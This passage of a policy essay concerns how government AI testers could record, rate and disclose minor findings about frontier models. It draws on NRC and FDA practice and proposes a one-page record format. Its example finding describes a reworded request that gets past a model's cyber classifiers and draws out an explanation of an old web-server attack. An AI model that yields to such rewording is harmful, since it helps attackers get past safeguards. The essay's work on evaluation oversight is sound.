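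Secrecy also hurts quality, because outsiders can't correct mistakes they can't see. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public can't judge whether the benchmarks in the government's unpublished evaluations are any good.

CAISI and UK AISI have more reason than a regulator to protect trade secrets, because developers can stop cooperating with them. A company that saw its classifier's design in a government report might never give the agency access to another model. But the agency can usually state its own rating without describing how the product works. The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that keeping it secret favours the largest AI companies and leaves everyone else to work without knowing what it says.

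Finally, a large evaluation can produce hundreds of small oddities, and a report that listed them all would make the few that matter hard to find. Developers would spend time answering questions about harmless failures, and journalists could make a model look dangerous just by counting them. This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't justify keeping no internal record, because a database entry takes little effort to write and ministers don't have to read it. The labour board posts memos from its advice division, but it doesn't write one for every charge that its regional offices dismiss.

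## How could such judgements be recorded without giving secrets away?

Agencies that test AI models could borrow practices from two older safety regulators that have long had to decide what to do with small findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, leaves most small findings out of its public reports but gives staff a formal way to disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves, including their disagreements.

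### Minor violations at nuclear plants

NRC inspectors colour-code each finding by safety significance, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. A problem too small to be Green is called minor. Under NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), a plant's operator must correct even minor violations, but inspectors don't routinely mention them in their reports. They may still list the operator's repair paperwork among the documents they reviewed, so the report can contain a slight sign of a minor violation.

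Inspectors sometimes have to write up a minor violation, for example to close a question that an earlier report left open. The NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026) provides a short form for this. The inspector describes the problem, explains why it is minor and states that the operator has acted to restore compliance. The entry must contain "enough detail to allow an informed, independent reader to understand the basis". An AI tester could fill in a similar form for a jailbreak in a few minutes.

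The NRC also has a procedure that lets inspectors drop a question if it is unclear whether a rule applies, finding out would take a lot of work, and the issue would be rated Green at worst. They then record the issue, the operator's position and why they think it unimportant. AI testers make a similar choice when they decide that an odd result isn't worth another week of testing.

In May 2026, the NRC raised its threshold for a finding. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the agency's executive director for operations, had proposed counting a problem as more than minor only if it has "some actual impact". A fault that causes an unplanned shutdown still qualifies, but one that might make the plant less reliable in future is minor. King expected fewer Green findings in public reports and warned that outsiders might lose confidence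 in the inspections. The commissioners approved the change in March, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), a memo from the NRC's acting secretary. The agency aims to finish assessing the effects in December 2028.

AI testers couldn't use this threshold, because before a model's release almost no finding has had any actual impact.

Leaving out minor violations saves time and keeps reports short, but it makes small problems harder to count, and such counts can be useful. Over ten years, NRC inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants find and fix their own problems, and only 12 (about 1%) were White. Nobody could have calculated that percentage if inspectors had recorded only the White findings. King drew on these figures to recommend ending a separate team inspection, but the commissioners decided to keep it in a smaller form.

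### Disagreeing on the record

An NRC employee who disagrees with a position can file a "non-concurrence" while the agency is still working on it, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has adopted it. NRC (2023) sets out the second procedure, which contractors can use too. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews the opinion. A senior manager then makes a decision and gives the reasons in writing, and the employee can appeal the decision. The agency keeps the file, and the employee can still go to the inspector general or Congress.

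Managers decide whether to make a non-concurrence form public (NRC, 2020). On the form, the employee gives reasons, describes the potential effect on the agency's mission and proposes alternatives. The employee also says whether managers should consider releasing the form. Bhatt, Nolan and Patton (2025), two senior engineers and a branch chief, said yes, and their form is public.

Publication can also take a long time. In October 2008, an employee named Architzel filed a differing opinion about how the NRC was closing a safety issue. The agency decided the appeal in November 2009, according to the NRC's file on the case. It released the papers in April 2010, 18 months after the filing, in response to public-records request *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (NRC, 2010).

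NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), although the agency makes thousands of decisions. This may be because most disagreements end in an informal talk, or because some employees fear for their careers. The NRC has studied reprisals against staff who raise concerns.

The main drawback is delay. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the target for differing opinions was 135, which the agency sometimes missed. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 business days for non-concurrences and 11–21 for differing opinions. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average.

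The faster process ranks each dispute by its safety significance and gives more resources to the important ones. This is generally sensible, but it could go wrong when the dispute is about significance. If a specialist objects that a colleague wrongly rated a jailbreak as minor, the agency might give the objection little attention because of that rating. Someone who had no part in the original rating should do the ranking.

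The NRC's new threshold for findings drew a dissent. King's paper lists a non-concurrence about it as a non-public attachment, and the table of sign-offs marks an official from one regional office as not concurring. An outsider can tell that somebody objected, and probably from which office, but can't read the reasons. An AI agency could disclose at least that much about an objection to a classified rating.

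### What the FDA publishes

The drug-approval law in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title requires the FDA to publish a package of review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, the 30 days start with the third public-records request for the package. The package includes a summary review with the conclusions of every discipline, such as medicine and statistics. In it, reviewers must record critical issues, disagreements with the company or within the review team, and how these were resolved, and explain any refusal to agree with the review's conclusions. The FDA must publish this summary within 48 hours of approval, unless it needs to remove confidential parts.

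Neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final. A director who disagrees with the summary review has to write a separate one. When the FDA approved the muscular-dystrophy drug eteplirsen in 2016, for example, the published files showed that a senior official had overruled the review team.

A similar rule would help AI testers whose reports pass through several offices. Under the FDA's rule, the two officials in the earlier invented example could still turn the same careful note into opposite briefings, but the original note would stay on record unchanged, and an official who rejected its conclusion would have to explain why. Managers probably also take more care before overruling anyone when they know that both views will become public.

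Preparing the documents takes staff time, and agencies can miss deadlines. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval* to complain about late publication. The law also lets the FDA withhold trade secrets, and the FDA names the officials involved only if they consent. The law's biggest gap is that the FDA has to publish a package only for drugs it approves, so it doesn't have to publish one if a company abandons a drug after a bad review.

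### Where the comparison with AI fails

A note about a minor fault in a nuclear plant remains useful for years because the plant runs for decades, but AI models change within weeks. OpenAI sent SecureBio an updated GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported a weakness in the first version, whereas the NRC allows 45 days for most inspection reports. Records of AI findings therefore have to identify the exact version, and someone has to look at them again when a new version arrives. Dissent also has to be handled quickly, because a dispute that took 21 business days would use up nearly all of a 30-day review.

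Publishing a finding about an AI model can help people misuse it. Anyone who reads the wording of a jailbreak can paste it in, whereas a report of a leaking valve at a nuclear plant doesn't help anyone make valves leak at another. AI findings are therefore closer to those from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) security inspections than to those from its safety inspections. The NRC withholds reports that contain sensitive security details, but it publishes the cover letters and sends the full reports to authorised state officials who can protect them.

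The biggest difference is that nuclear operators and drug companies need a licence or an approval, so they can't refuse inspection just because they dislike what the regulator publishes. CAISI and UK AISI rely on voluntary access, so to publish their findings they need either the developer's agreement in advance or a law that requires disclosure.

Nuclear inspectors also have detailed written rules for judging a plant. AI testers have few comparable rules, so the word "minor" conveys less by itself, and the reasons for the judgement matter more.

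### Proposals for AI, and the bills in Congress

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for jailbreak reports. The process would coordinate information sharing across the government and authorise public disclosure "in a manner that minimizes security risk". CNAS also wants both bodies to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

The proposal would probably produce better records of minor jailbreaks, because officials would have to receive, reproduce and rate each report. The person who sent the report would also notice if nobody replied. But the proposal covers only reported jailbreaks, and government testers find many weaknesses themselves. The agencies that rate a jailbreak would also decide what to publish about it, so they could withhold an embarrassing rating.

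The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors to test models against cyber standards, so that setting the standards is separate from assessing the models. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, which also uses outside assessors. The group also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early.

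An outside assessor would have to give the NSA its results, so a second organisation would hold a record of the findings. If the NSA then called a problem minor, an inspector general could compare the two accounts, though the public might still see neither. Published criteria for trusted partners would make favouritism easier to spot, but they wouldn't show how testers rate findings.

Several bills would change how the US government oversees frontier models. None seems to have become law by early December 2026.

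| Bill | Last known stage | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A House committee advanced it in June | Would establish CAISI in law and order a study of whether it needs more powers |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not introduced as of the summer | Would have CAISI license independent auditors, and require frontier developers to use one |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced by about August | Early attempts to govern frontier models and restrictions on them |

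Transformer's account of the first two bills doesn't mention any duty to record individual findings or publish severity ratings. The licensed auditors would probably write reports, but developers wouldn't have to follow their recommendations. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The Center for American Progress goes further, calling for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. Such a law would have forced officials to explain the Fable 5 decision, but it wouldn't cover minor findings, because those don't lead to restrictions. To cover those, a law would have to require a record whenever a tester closes a finding, even if nobody acts on it.

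### A one-page record of a minor finding

The old attack from the earlier invented example, which two public models would also explain, shows what such a record could contain.

In the table, "later" means six months after the model's release, provided the weakness no longer helps attackers. "Restricted" means that only staff who need the entry for their work, the agency's inspector general, or a legislative committee could read it.

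| Field | Example entry | Outside access |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 41 of 2026, October 12 | At once |
| Subject | Cyber safeguards | At once |
| Model version | Developer, model name and exact build | On the model's release |
| Finding | Reworded request gets an explanation of an old attack on web servers | Later |
| Evidence | 14 of 20 tries, with classifiers on | Later |
| Exact wording and run logs | Location of the files | Restricted |
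| Comparison | Two public models explained it in 15 and 17 of 20 tries | Later |
| Rating | Minor | At once |
| Reasons | Attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and the answer contains no working code | Later |
| Gaps | Nobody has tried the wording on unfixed flaws or in long agent tasks | Restricted until someone runs those tests |
| What would change the rating | Working code for an unfixed flaw, or a stronger effect in combination with another finding | Later |
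| Dissent | One specialist would rate it moderate because of the gaps | Existence at once, reasons later, name restricted |
| Decision | Team leader closed it without action | Later, with the name restricted |
| Next review | January 12, 2027, or when a new version arrives | At once |

On October 12, the public would learn only that testers had rated a cyber finding minor, that somebody disagreed, and when the testers would look at it again. This information would be of little use to an attacker. Because the records are numbered consecutively, a jump from 41 to 43 would show that one was missing.

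The list of gaps needs more protection than the finding, because an attacker could use it to decide what to try next. The list is also the most useful entry for an investigator. If criminals later used similar wording, as in the earlier example, an investigator could see from this record that the testers had found the weakness, had not tried it on worse requests, and had ignored a colleague who wanted them to.

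Writing the record might take 15 minutes. If an evaluation produces 50 minor findings, that comes to:

50 × 0.25 hours = 12.5 hours

That is less than two working days for one person, though a developer might produce several versions with similar faults. Testers could record many examples of the same weakness together, as the NRC does when examples share a cause and need the same repair.

An agency may still prefer not to sign a decision to take no action, because American disclosure law would probably treat the signed decision as final. A statute could remove that incentive by requiring the record and setting a release date for each field.

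The Commerce Department's inspector general could read CAISI's restricted entries, and the NSA has its own inspector general. Congress would have to decide which committees could see the entries. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already handles secret material, but its remit would probably need to be extended to cover UK AISI.

### Counts, delays and a bare statement

An agency that won't publish individual records could still publish **yearly counts by severity**. Suppose it reports that it tested 20 models and made 6 serious, 30 moderate and 240 minor findings. Outsiders would learn that the testers do find things, and what share they consider minor. After a few years, they could compare the counts with real incidents. The counts should cover a whole year, because if the agency tested only one model in a month, outsiders might be able to tell which model that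 month's findings were about.

The agency could lower its figures by changing the definitions. The NRC's public reports will probably contain fewer Green findings after May 2026 even if plants are no safer than before. Testers could also merge findings, search less thoroughly or mention problems only by phone. To make this harder, the agency should publish its definitions, the number of models tested and the hours spent testing. When it changes a definition, it should rate one year's findings under both the old and new definitions.

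An inspector general could check the ratings too. If the inspector re-rates 59 randomly chosen minor findings and agrees with every one, the share of wrong ratings is probably below 5%, or 12 of the 240. To catch findings that nobody recorded, the inspector would also have to pick logged runs in which a safeguard failed and see whether each had a matching record.

**Delayed release** would give outsiders much more information, because they could read the reviewer's reasons and judge whether the reviewer was right. Researchers could learn which kinds of weakness testers tend to underrate. The records would come too late to affect the model's release, but they could improve tests of later models. Delay works less well for open-weight models, since people can keep running a vulnerable copy for years.

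If the six-month delay starts only when a manager closes a finding, the agency could prolong it indefinitely by leaving the finding open. It is safer to start the delay on the day the model is released. The agency might also extend the delay repeatedly or black out everything interesting, so a named official should have to give written reasons for each extension, and the inspector general should be able to read the full text.

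The least revealing measure is **a public statement that a review took place**. Similarly, when NRC inspectors read evaluations by the nuclear industry's own safety institute, they state in their inspection report that they completed the review but leave out the institute's conclusions. An AI agency could state that it had tested a particular model on certain dates for cyber and biological risks. Outsiders would then know that the government had seen the model, which is often unclear now, and Congress would know what to ask about.

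Such a statement can easily sound more reassuring than it should. An agency could call a two-hour test a review, or write that it found nothing "of more than minor significance". The NRC uses almost the same phrase, and its manual explains that inspectors may have seen minor problems, checked only a sample or lacked the right expertise. Most readers of an AI announcement wouldn't know that. The statement should therefore say which version was tested, on which subjects and for how many hours, and whether the testers recorded any minor findings.

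The agency would also have to publish a statement for every model it tests. If it published statements only after good results, its silence about a model would suggest a serious problem. Companies would then press for a statement before release, and testers would have a reason to call a doubtful finding minor. If the form and publication date were fixed, neither the agency nor the developer could use the timing to send a message.
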